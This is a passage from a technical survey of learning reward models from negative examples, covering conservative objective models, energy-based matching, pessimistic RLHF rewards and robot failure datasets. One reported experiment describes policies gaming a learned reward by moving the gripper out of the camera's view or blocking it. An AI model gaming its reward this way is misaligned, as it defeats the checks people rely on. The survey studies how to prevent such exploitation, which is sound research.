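The coefficient $\alpha$ trades caution against accuracy, like the penalty weight in CQL. If it is too large, every unfamiliar design scores below the data, and the final search never moves beyond known designs. Some endpoints are real improvements, which the ascent is meant to find, and the penalty lowers their scores too.

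A good value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the scores, and the designer can't tune it without measuring new designs. Trabucco and colleagues therefore limit the gap between endpoints and data instead:

$$\min_f\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[f(x)]\le\tau.$$

Training raises $\alpha$ while the gap exceeds $\tau$ and lowers $\alpha$ otherwise. Once the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same $\tau$ can work for many tasks. Trabucco and colleagues used 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and 2.0 for all tasks with discrete ones. With these values, the endpoints may still score somewhat above the data on average, which leaves room for a better design.

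They also prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction over the endpoints is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly with the design, uses a simplified model of neural networks, and adds noise to the ascent. The bound for the single design that the final search returns has an extra offset, which grows with that design's distance from the endpoints reached from other data.

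#### Results on design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues had each method propose 128 designs for each of seven tasks and recorded the best true score among them. The normalised average was 0.985 for COMs, 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary network, and 0.852 for ascent on the mean of an ensemble. COMs were among the best methods on four of the tasks. On the protein task and the two DNA tasks, ordinary gradient ascent did about as well as COMs.

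The median of the 128 designs is probably more relevant to reward learning, since an offline learner ends up with one policy and can't try 128. By that measure COMs averaged 0.590 and the next best method 0.574. One task is especially close to policy learning, because each design is the 5,126 weights of a controller for the simulated hopper. The best COMs controller scored about 1.3 times as high as the best from any other method. But the median COMs controller scored only 0.375, and the dataset already contained one that scored 1.0.

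#### What carries over to a reward

The search carries over easily, because the reward network can be differentiated with respect to a state-action pair like any other input. Demonstrations have no counterpart to the measured scores, however, and without such scores the constraint loses most of its use. The earlier example has four pairs, with data frequencies $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0,\,0)$ and negative frequencies $(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.5,\,0)$. If we minimise half the sum of squared rewards under the constraint, the solution for any $\tau \geq 0$ is a reward of zero everywhere. For $\tau=-1$ it is $(0.79,\,0.53,\,-1.32,\,0)$, which is the earlier solution multiplied by 2.6, so $\tau$ sets the scale of the reward and not the degree of caution.

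A positive $\tau$ is also too loose for a planner. In the five-state chain, the planner leaves state 3 if state 5 scores more than a ninth higher than state 3.

Gradient ascent can also miss errors that a planner would find, because it searches only locally. Suppose the search in the chain starts from a demonstrated state and moves to a neighbouring state whenever that state has a higher reward. Under the faulty table, states 1 to 5 have rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2. The search stops at state 3, because state 4 has a lower reward, and never finds the error in state 5. The planner finds it because the later rewards outweigh the low reward in state 4.

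### Sampling with noise

Random noise can carry a search past a low stretch like state 4. Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, show that with suitable noise, COMs become energy-based models. These are generative models that give each input $x$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-E(x))$, where $E$ is a learned energy. If $r=-E$, fitting the model by maximum likelihood raises $r$ on the data and lowers it on samples from the model, which is the COMs penalty with a different sampler.

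The usual sampler is Langevin sampling, which adds a random vector $z$ to each step of the ascent:

$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x r(x)+\epsilon z.$$

With small steps and a long enough run, noisy ascent visits inputs in proportion to $\exp r(x)$. Ascent without noise only finds peaks, so its negatives are less varied. Beckham and Pal demonstrated this on a toy problem in which valid designs lie on a spiral and the best ones are near its centre. Noise made the samples more diverse, but they struggled to find an $\alpha$ that kept samples both on the spiral and near the centre. They attribute this to using one network both to predict scores and to model which designs are valid, and they got better samples with two separate networks.

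Demonstrations come without scores, so only the likelihood part of the loss remains. The best fit is then $r(x)=\log p(x)$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the frequency of $x$ in the data. This reward measures how common $x$ is, which does not always match what the expert wanted. Suppose an expert spends 50 steps in a queue and 10 at the counter. The learned rewards are $\log(50/60)=-0.18$ for the queue and $\log(10/60)=-1.79$ for the counter, so a planner stays in the queue forever. The ordinary maximum-entropy update would correct this because the planner would visit the queue more often than the expert did, but a sampler that ignores the dynamics provides no such correction.

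#### Energy-based distribution matching

Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, avoid the queue problem by using the network as a policy. The network outputs a number $f(s,a)$ for each action, and the policy picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp f(s,a)$. Adding the same constant to every output in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) uses this freedom to model how often the expert visits each state:

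$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp f(s,a),\qquad p_\theta(s)\propto\exp V(s).$$

Training adds a second term to the behavioural cloning loss, which raises $V$ on demonstrated states and lowers it on states sampled from $p_\theta$. When we add the two, the values of $V$ on demonstrated states cancel, and the full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\theta}[V(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[f(s,a)].$$

CQL's log-sum-exp penalty has the same form, but it computes the first term on recorded states. EDM therefore also lowers values in states missing from the recordings.

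Jarrett and colleagues show that $f$ can be read as a Q-function with entropy bonuses, so these negatives lower a long-run value rather than a reward. To recover a reward, we would have to subtract the discounted value of the next state, which requires knowing the transitions.

The negatives come from Langevin sampling. Each run continues from a stored earlier sample or occasionally starts at a random point in the state space, so sampling, unlike ascent from the data, can reach an isolated error like the one in state 5.

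### Whether the policy visits the sampled states

Jarrett and colleagues present $p_\theta$ as a model of the states that the learned policy visits. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that it may be unrelated to those states, because its formula contains no transition probabilities. In their simplest example, no action changes the state, so every policy stays in the starting state, but $p_\theta$ can still be uniform over all states. More generally, we can change $p_\theta$ as much as we like by adding a function of the state to the outputs $f(s,\cdot)$, without changing the policy or the states it visits.

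This objection is correct, and the original paper partly concedes it. Jarrett and colleagues write that the dynamics no longer link the policy to the state model and that only the shared parameters do, which they call "the price we pay." After the critique, they published a blog post acknowledging the problem with their notation.

EDM's sampled negatives therefore can't show where the policy's mistakes lead. If a slightly wrong steering angle takes a car onto the verge, a rollout would reveal the verge as a place to correct. EDM's sampler reaches the verge only if the network already assigns it a high value. The method is better understood as a search for overrated states, which may still be useful as negatives even if the policy never visits them.

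Swamy and colleagues also argue that sharing parameters can push a policy that already matches the expert's away from it. Their example has two states, two actions and a single parameter $\theta$. The policy takes the second action with probability $e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$ in state 1 and $e^{\theta/2}/(1+e^{\theta/2})$ in state 2. The expert has $\theta=1$. At that value the cloning loss has zero gradient, but the log-probability the model assigns to state 2 has a derivative of −0.245 with respect to $\theta$. Demonstrations in state 2 therefore push $\theta$ below 1, even with unlimited data.

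The calculation leaves out state 1, where the corresponding rate is +0.175. The two rates cancel if the expert spends 58% of its time in state 1, which is the share the model assigns. The real share depends on the dynamics, so there is no reason to expect it to be 58%, and the conclusion stands.

However, this depends on the network having too few parameters. A network that can shift the outputs in each state separately can fit both the expert's actions and the expert's state frequencies. The best fit is $f(s,a)=\log p(s,a)$ plus a constant, where $p(s,a)$ is the frequency of the pair in the expert's data, and the resulting policy is exactly the expert's. Real networks fall between these extremes. With a flexible network and plenty of data, EDM and cloning should learn the same policy, so any advantage of EDM has to come from small datasets.

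The experiments roughly fit this. On four simulated control tasks with 1 to 15 demonstrations, Jarrett and colleagues found that EDM did as well as or better than the alternatives, and its gains were clearest when there were few demonstrations. On intensive-care records with four possible combinations of treatment, EDM predicted the doctors' choice 72.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for cloning. The two methods differ only in the extra term, so the sampled states probably caused the gain. However, the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so this comparison barely tests how the methods handle unfamiliar states.

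Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, later used EDM as a baseline on three of the same control tasks. Their method, which uses learned transition probabilities instead of sampled negatives, did better overall, and IQ-Learn came closest to it. They left EDM out of their robot experiments because it can't handle continuous actions.

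### A language model's best answers as negatives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a learned reward, which scores a response $a$ to a prompt $x$. The reward is usually learned from preferences, which are pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Learning from preferences is easier than learning from demonstrations alone, because each pair includes an example of a worse response. The task also has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so it doesn't need a transition function.

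The usual protection against overrated responses is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from a reference model's.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward itself cautious. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it on

$$\min_r\max_{\pi}\;\big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\beta\,L_D(r).$$

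Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of a policy's responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $L_D(r)$ is the error in predicting the recorded preferences. The first part resembles the maximum-entropy objective, with the reference model in the expert's place. The second part keeps the reward consistent with the preferences, and a larger $\beta$ makes the reward less pessimistic. Xu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned reward predicts the preferences about as well as the original. PET therefore uses reward ambiguity by searching, among rewards that fit the data about equally well, for one that gives the policy the smallest advantage over the reference.

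#### Why best-of-n removes the inner search

The inner maximisation normally requires training a new policy after every change to the reward. PET restricts the policies to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from a fixed model and returns the one that some reward ranks highest. Among these policies, the one that ranks by $r$ does best under $r$, so the solution is known in advance and no policy needs training. For example, if $r$ scores three responses 1, 3 and 2, choosing by $r$ gets a score of 3, and choosing by any other reward gets at most 3.

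The gradient is also simple, because PET can treat the highest-scoring response as fixed. A small change to $r$ can change which response scores highest only when two are nearly tied, and then the choice between them hardly matters. For each prompt, PET draws $n$ responses, lowers the reward of the highest-scoring one, raises the reward of a response from the reference model, and adds the gradient of the preference error.

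The preference error also gives good responses some protection. If the winning response is better than the reference, lowering its reward will often also lower the reward of similar responses that people preferred, which increases $L_D$. With demonstrations instead of preferences, the loss would reduce to the plain reward loss with best-of-$n$ negatives, which lacks this protection.

#### The guarantee

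Let $\hat\pi$ be the best-of-$n$ policy on the learned reward, and $\pi$ any other best-of-$n$ policy with the same base model and the same $n$. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^*(\pi)-V^*(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)}{4}\sqrt{\frac{6\log(M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$V^*$ is the average true reward, $N$ is the number of recorded preferences, rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $M$ measures how many different rewards the network can represent. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that training solves the min-max problem exactly.

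The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ describes how well the data cover $\pi$. For a candidate reward $r$, write $e_r(x,a_1,a_2)$ for the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference according to $r$. Then

$$C_\pi=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_1\sim\pi,\,a_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[e_r^2]}}\right\}.$$

The paper's formula omits the square root, but without it the ratio would grow without limit as $r$ approaches the true reward. The numerator is positive when $r$ underrates $\pi$ relative to the reference, so $C_\pi$ is small if every reward that is accurate on the recorded pairs is also unlikely to underrate $\pi$ by much. The formula doesn't account for overrating because the pessimistic training deals with it. If the recordings contain nothing like $\pi$'s responses, $C_\pi$ can be infinite, and the learned policy may be much worse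 than $\pi$.

The bound can be very loose, because the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ grows from about 14 at $R=1$ to over 22,000 at $R=5$. Coverage also matters, since raising $C_\pi$ from 1 to 2 increases the data required for the same bound about sixfold.

#### Results on summaries

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts and their summaries. The policy and the reward were both Pythia-1b, a small language model, and PET used $n=64$. Qwen-2.5-32B compared each generated summary with a human-written one. The table shows how often the generated summary won after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The KL columns show the policy's distance from the reference model.

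| Reward | Win rate, KL penalty | KL | Win rate, no penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward led to very poor summaries, but the pessimistic reward didn't. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate, probably because the combination was too cautious.

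PET's best win rate was barely higher than that of the ordinary reward with its usual KL penalty (41.4% against 40.5%, averaged over two random seeds). In a direct comparison, the judge preferred PET's summaries 57.2% of the time. PET was about even with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. PET's main benefit is therefore that it made the KL penalty unnecessary.

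On IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 and direct preference optimization scored 95.0. With a second seed, PET's average fell to 96.1, so that seed scored about 93.9.

Xu and colleagues also used best-of-$n$ sampling as the final policy, with the following win rates.

| Reward | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
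| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The paper's caption names IMDB, but the figures match its summarisation results. PET's advantage falls from 9.8 points at $n=16$ to 2.6 points at $n=128$. The ordinary reward does better as $n$ grows, so best-of-$n$ sampling was apparently still too weak to seriously exploit that reward's errors.

### Instability and forgotten negatives

Each update changes the reward, and with it the next negatives. This can go on forever. Suppose the network has one parameter $\theta$ and gives demonstrated inputs a reward of 0, input A a reward of $\theta$ and input B a reward of $-\theta$. If $\theta=0.3$, the search finds A. A step of 0.5 lowers $\theta$ to −0.2, so B now has a reward of 0.2 and the search finds B. The next step corrects B's reward but brings $\theta$ back to 0.3, so A is overrated again.

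Smaller steps reduce these swings. PET's learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate Xu and colleagues used for PPO, and PET starts from a reward that already fits the preferences. Because it has no trained policy, it also avoids a common source of instability, in which the policy and the reward are each trained against the other while both are changing.

Keeping old negatives is a more direct remedy. If the sample contains A and B in equal numbers, their effects on $\theta$ cancel, so even a weak squared penalty brings $\theta$ to 0. COMs and PET generate new negatives at every step and keep none, so only the network's weights preserve earlier corrections. EDM stores its samples, but mainly as starting points for further sampling. CLARE keeps the rollouts of earlier policies.

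*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method, Adv-RM, that keeps every negative. It searches for responses that score higher than a good ordinary response but have very high uncertainty, as measured using two reward models. It adds about 1,000 of these to the preference data, each as the worse response in a pair, and trains a new reward model from scratch. The next round repeats the search against the new model. Retraining on all the pairs collected so far makes forgetting less likely but requires a full training run each round.

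The uncertainty test should also reduce false negatives, because a high score alone isn't enough to label a response negative. But the label still depends on the assumption that an unfamiliar response is probably bad, which will sometimes be wrong.

### When the final optimiser is stronger

A reward that holds up under the search used in training may still fail under a stronger one. Trabucco and colleagues therefore take 50 ascent steps both in training and in the final search, so that the final search stays where training has lowered the predictions. When they ran the final search longer, the designs found with an ordinary network soon got worse, while those found with COMs stayed much more stable. This is encouraging, but it only tests more steps of the same kind of search.

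PET provides a harder test because its PPO policy moved much further from the base model than best-of-$n$ sampling can. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base model, so its KL divergence from that model can't exceed $\log n$, or about 4.2 for $n=64$. Unpenalised PPO reached a KL divergence of 114, although Xu and colleagues measured this from the same model at a lower sampling temperature, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable. The pessimistic reward still produced good summaries, even though the policy was far outside the range its theorem covers. Presumably the corrections spread to other bad responses through the shared weights. The best-of-$n$ results don't add to this evidence, because Xu and colleagues changed $n$ in training and in the final search together.

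Adv-RM stops once its own search no longer succeeds, which happened after two rounds. This stopping rule is sensible, but a different search might still succeed.

It is also unclear whether robustness in a one-step task would carry over to a long one. In a one-step task, a response that the reward overrates by 0.1 gains only 0.1, but in a long task with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in a state overrated by 0.1 gains 10 in total. A search that scores inputs one at a time can easily pass over this 0.1 error in favour of a larger one elsewhere, even though a planner would leave the states covered by the data to exploit it.

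## Negatives from unlabelled recordings and constructed failures

Perturbation, model rollouts and search all produce negatives that may never occur in reality, but recordings of real behaviour don't have this problem. Robotics laboratories often keep logs of half-trained policies and clumsy human attempts, and most of this behaviour is probably worse than the expert's. The simplest way to use these logs is to treat every state in them as a negative.

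Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, start from this idea. Their method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), trains a network $R(s)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, to tell demonstrated states from unlabelled ones. It then uses $R$ as the reward for every recorded step and trains a policy on the result with offline reinforcement learning. With $E$ for the demonstrations and $U$ for the unlabelled recordings, the basic loss is

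$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

### Good behaviour among the negatives

Suppose 300 of 1,000 unlabelled recordings show the task being completed. The second term lowers the reward on all 1,000, so the 300 successes are false negatives.

The damage depends on how flexible the network is. If the reward is a table with one score per state, the best score for a state is $p/(p+u)$, where $p$ and $u$ are its frequencies in the demonstrations and the unlabelled data. A state that occurs only in successful behaviour has $u=0.3p$ and scores 0.77, which is too low but still well above the 0 given to a state that occurs only in failures. The damage is worse with a network that can recognise individual recordings, because it can bring the loss to zero by giving 1 to every demonstration and 0 to everything else. That reward scores the 300 unlabelled successes the same as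 the 700 failures, so it can't train a policy to prefer the successes.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes the same problem in adversarial imitation, where the negatives are the policy's own attempts. As the policy improves, more of its attempts succeed. The classifier can then separate the successful attempts from the demonstrations only by irrelevant features, such as the lighting in a camera image.

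### The positive-unlabelled correction

Both papers borrow a remedy from positive-unlabelled learning, the study of classifiers trained without labelled negatives. Let $\eta$ be the share of the unlabelled data that is good, and assume that this good part has the same distribution as the demonstrations. With $F$ for the failures, any average over the unlabelled data is then a mixture of two averages:

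$$\mathbb{E}_U[\,\cdot\,]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[\,\cdot\,]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[\,\cdot\,].$$

We want the loss on the failures, but nobody has labelled them. Rearranging the mixture gives it in terms of data that we do have:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[-\log(1-R)]=\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-R)].$$

Adding the loss on successes, $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log R]$, completes the corrected loss.

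Suppose at some point in training $-\log(1-R)$ averages 2.0 on good recordings and 0.5 on failures. If 30% of the unlabelled recordings are good, the average over all of them is $0.3\times2.0+0.7\times0.5=0.95$. Subtracting $0.3\times2.0$ leaves 0.35, the failures' contribution.

If we guess that only 10% are good, the subtraction leaves 0.75, more than half of which still comes from good recordings. If we guess 50%, it leaves −0.05, but a true loss of this kind can't be negative.

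With a tabular reward, the corrected loss gives each state a score of $gp/u$, capped at 1, where $g$ is the guessed share. The table below shows the scores when the true share is 30%.

| Where the state occurs | No correction | Guess 10% | Guess 30% | Guess 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in successes | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Four times as often in successes | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Equally often in both | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
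| Only in failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct guess, the score is the probability that an unlabelled visit to the state comes from a good recording. If the guess is too low, everything looks like failure. A guess that is too high hides the difference between the first two rows, so a policy no longer learns to avoid states that also appear fairly often in failures.

The 50% guess also makes the loss unstable. In the first two rows, $-\log(1-R)$ gets a negative total weight, so pushing $R$ towards 1 lowers the loss without limit. A flexible network can do this even when the guess is correct, by singling out demonstrated states that have no exact match in the unlabelled data. Xu and Denil therefore use a non-negative version, which replaces the estimated failure loss with

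$$\max\big(-\beta,\;\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-R)]\big),$$

where $\beta\ge0$ allows for some sampling noise. ORIL's published algorithm has no such limit and relies on altering the input images at random and training the reward on only half of the unlabelled data. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) is a more recent offline method that uses the non-negative version.

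The plain reward loss, $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]$, hardly needs the correction. If we substitute the mixture into it, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_F[r]-\mathbb{E}_E[r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_U[r]-\mathbb{E}_E[r]}{1-\eta},$$

so the false negatives change only the scale. The earlier example with four state-action pairs already illustrates this. Its negative frequencies, $(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.5,\,0)$, are an even mixture of the expert's own, $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0,\,0)$, and a failure that always visits the third pair. With only the failure as the negative, the learned reward would be $(0.6,\,0.4,\,-1,\,0)$, exactly twice the reward found before.

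Both losses treat good behaviour as failure if it looks different from the demonstrations. If the expert always passes an obstacle on the left and some unlabelled recordings succeed by passing it on the right, the correction subtracts only the left-hand route, so the right-hand route remains among the failures even if we know $\eta$ exactly.

### Guessing the share

The share $\eta$ is rarely known. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes it is given, as earlier work does, but allows it to be estimated from the data. According to *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), simple estimates tend to be too high when the positive and negative classes overlap, though a penalty on impossible mixtures can remove this bias. In robot recordings, the two classes overlap a great deal because successful and failed attempts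 usually start the same way.

In a fixed dataset, the share stays constant. Xu and Denil point out that the share should rise during online training as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed and choose its value by trial and error. A method that uses rollouts of the current policy as unlabelled data would have the same difficulty, even if a learned dynamics model generated the rollouts.

### Experiments with unlabelled data

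Xu and Denil tested the correction on three simulated tasks: walking and lifting an object, with 50 demonstrations each, and stacking cubes, with 200. In adversarial imitation, every method came close to the expert at walking. The corrected method learned lifting faster than the ordinary one and came close to the expert. On stacking, the ordinary classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected method did much better but still fell short of the best possible performance.

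They also checked the classifiers on demonstrations held out from training. The ordinary classifier increasingly rejected these as the policy improved, while the corrected one kept accepting all of them. Low values of $\eta$ made the classifier reject nearly everything and high values made it accept nearly everything, as expected from the table. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting.

Their other experiment is closer to the problem of reward extrapolation error. They trained a reward network on states with known rewards and let a policy optimise it in the simulator. After dropping the object in the lifting task, the policy kept a high reward by moving the gripper out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, it blocked the camera's view of the cubes.

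Xu and Denil then trained a second classifier to recognise states like those with known rewards, and set the reward to zero elsewhere. Treating all of the policy's experience as negative made the predicted rewards too low. The correction gave the smallest prediction errors, and the lifting policy trained with it did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the unlabelled states came from the policy's latest attempts, which an offline learner can't collect.

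ORIL uses only fixed data. For each of four manipulation tasks, Żołna and colleagues took 8,000 recordings, randomly chose one in sixteen of the successful ones as demonstrations, and hid the rewards on the rest. The table gives returns for two of the tasks, Slide and Stack Banana, averaged over three seeds. The return is the number of steps, out of 400, on which the task is in its solved state. "Flat reward" means a reward of 1 on every demonstration and 0 on everything else.

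| | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Flat reward | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier without correction | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier with correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction raised the return by 41 on Slide and by 25 on Stack Banana. The flat reward, which a fully overfitted classifier would produce, did far worse on Slide than the uncorrected classifier. Much of the benefit therefore comes from stopping the network from memorising which recordings are demonstrations.

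Żołna and colleagues set $\eta=0.5$ for every task, although they estimated that about 25% of the manipulation recordings were successful. The true share was probably higher. At 25%, using one in sixteen successes as demonstrations would give about 125 per task, but the four tasks had between 161 and 298. ORIL also worked fairly well in a second set of tasks when they doubled some datasets by adding recordings of poor policies. On a simulated walker, ORIL's score rose by 1%, while the score from cloning all the recordings fell by 37%. On a humanoid runner, ORIL's score fell by 27%.

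This suggests that the guess doesn't have to be accurate, but the reward may not fully explain the results. The offline algorithm copies a recorded action only if its value function rates that action above the policy's own choice, which also filters out poor recordings. The demonstrations were also a random sample of the successes, so the assumption behind the correction held by design. That assumption would be less accurate if the demonstrations came from a human expert and the unlabelled recordings were a robot's own attempts.

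### Failures made from successful videos

If the recordings are labelled as successes or failures, the share of successes does not have to be guessed. In 2026, several groups made or collected failures to train reward models for robots. These are vision-language models, networks pretrained on images and text, which take a video of a robot as input and score its progress on a written instruction. Large robot datasets contain mostly successes, so they give the models few examples that deserve a low score. The labelled failures supply information that an offline learner with only demonstrations does not have.

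*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) constructs failures without recording any new behaviour. Its models score a video from 1 for no progress to 5 for completion, and it creates low-scoring examples by either changing the instruction or keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is changed to cleaning the pot. A vision-language model then checks each example and discards it if the score doesn't fit, which should remove many false negatives, such as a shortened video in which the robot has already finished.

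The dataset has 54,135 examples, including real policy rollouts scored by people, and 2,831 of the examples are a human-checked test set. The table shows how the training data affected the error of a four-billion-parameter model, measured in points on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole test set | Real rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and real rollouts | 1.450 | 0.797 |
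| The same plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without constructed failures made the model worse on the full test set, probably because every demonstration had the top score, so the model learned to give high scores to anything that resembled a demonstration.

Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are not enough for a general reward model. But adding constructed failures to the training data made almost no difference on the real rollouts, and all the other failures in their test set are relabelled or shortened videos. So the ablation shows that constructed failures help a model recognise more failures of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about real failures on other robots.

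On a real robot, learning from the rewards of a larger RoboReward model raised success in 20 trials per task from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Rewards from a person raised it to 75% and 90%.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what a reward model can learn from edited recordings. Shortened videos teach it to give partial credit for unfinished work. Changing the instruction paired with a video teaches it to check which task it is judging, but doesn't provide examples of failure under the original instruction, such as putting the right object in the wrong place. Other methods play videos backwards to show progress being undone, though real failures, such as dropping an object, happen forwards in time and may look different.

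In a comparison of 27 evaluators, RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts and worst at detecting lost progress. This fits its training data, in which failures made by shortening successful videos never show the robot undoing its own work.

### Failures made in simulation

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) disturb a simulated robot during a task to make it fail. Turning off collision avoidance makes the arm hit an object or the table, shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on empty space, and random rotations while the arm carries an object make the object fall. Unlike Gaussian perturbation of recorded states, this method changes the robot's motion and the simulator computes the consequences, so the resulting states are reachable, at least in the simulator.

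The reward label rises as the robot makes progress, falls after a collision, missed grasp or drop, and rises again if the robot recovers. Fang and colleagues also check that each disturbance had the intended effect, because a shifted gripper sometimes picks up the object anyway. Labelling that attempt a failure would create a false negative.

The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, of which 12,481 come from this pipeline and the rest from existing datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.081 when its training data included failures and 0.131 when it didn't. The error was higher on real robot videos, at 0.259.

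On a real robot, Fang and colleagues added the learned reward to an online learning method that already penalised every step before completion. Over ten trials per task, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket, gains of only two and three successes.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected the failures in *RoboFailAtlas* by running a pretrained robot policy on 85 tasks in two simulation platforms. They kept all 124,354 trajectories, of which 85,969 were failures. For a subset of 29,500, they recorded when each failure happened, which of 36 types it was, and whether the robot recovered. A language model drafted these annotations, and its labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between people.

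They then used different rewards to train policies on five simulated tasks, and tested each policy on 100 scenes per task. Average success was 38.0% before this training, 40.8% with the simulator's own success signal, and 40.0% with a learned reward for progress and completion. It was 50.6% when the learned reward also penalised predicted failures.

Both learned rewards came from models trained on the same trajectories, including failures, and the model without failure penalties predicted progress slightly better. The improvement therefore came from labelling what went wrong and penalising it.

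Earlier reward models were poor at separating successes from failures among these trajectories. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.52 and DenseReward scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, while the new model scored 0.995. The comparison favours the new model because it had trained on the same tasks in the same simulator. Still, the earlier models' low scores suggest that constructed failures don't cover a real policy's mistakes very well.

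Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of tasks while keeping the training data at 4,739 trajectories. Going from 10 tasks to 50 lowered the progress error across all 50 from 0.176 to 0.126, but raised it on the original 10 from 0.120 to 0.139. With a fixed number of trajectories, covering more kinds of failure leaves fewer examples of each.

### Comparing sources of failures

The papers above use different models, tasks and tests, so their results don't show which source of failures is best. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four sources on five tabletop tasks, with the same successful robot demonstrations throughout. The sources, from most to least expensive per recording, are as follows:

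| Source | How it produces a failure | Labels | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator guides the arm through a mistake, resets the objects and replays the motion | Human | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | A pretrained policy attempts the task on the robot | Human | 20 |
| Human video | A person does the task wrongly by hand | Human | 20 |
| Simulation | A program disturbs a successful demonstration in a simulated copy of the scene | Automatic | 30 |

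The unlabelled recordings include some successes. A policy rollout takes about half as much work to collect as a kinesthetic recording, and human video doesn't need the robot. Simulation needs one real demonstration and some work to build the scene, but further failures then take almost no work to produce.

For each source, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer, a reward model already trained on successful and failed attempts by many robots. They tested the fine-tuned models on 250 real rollouts, half from each of two policies that had supplied no training data. People gave each rollout partial credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the main measure was how well each model's rewards ranked the rollouts.

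With five recordings per task, every source helped. Kinesthetic teaching helped most, and human video ranked rollouts better than the policy's own failures did, even though it shows a hand instead of a robot arm. More data from the cheap sources didn't always help:

| Source | 10 recordings per task | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rollouts | As good as five kinesthetic recordings | Worse than no fine-tuning |
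| Human video | Little change | Little change |
| Simulation | Better than with five | Worse than no fine-tuning at 25 to 30 |

The decline may be due to training for too long rather than to the extra failures themselves, because the number of training steps grew with the number of recordings. A comparison at equal training length would settle this.

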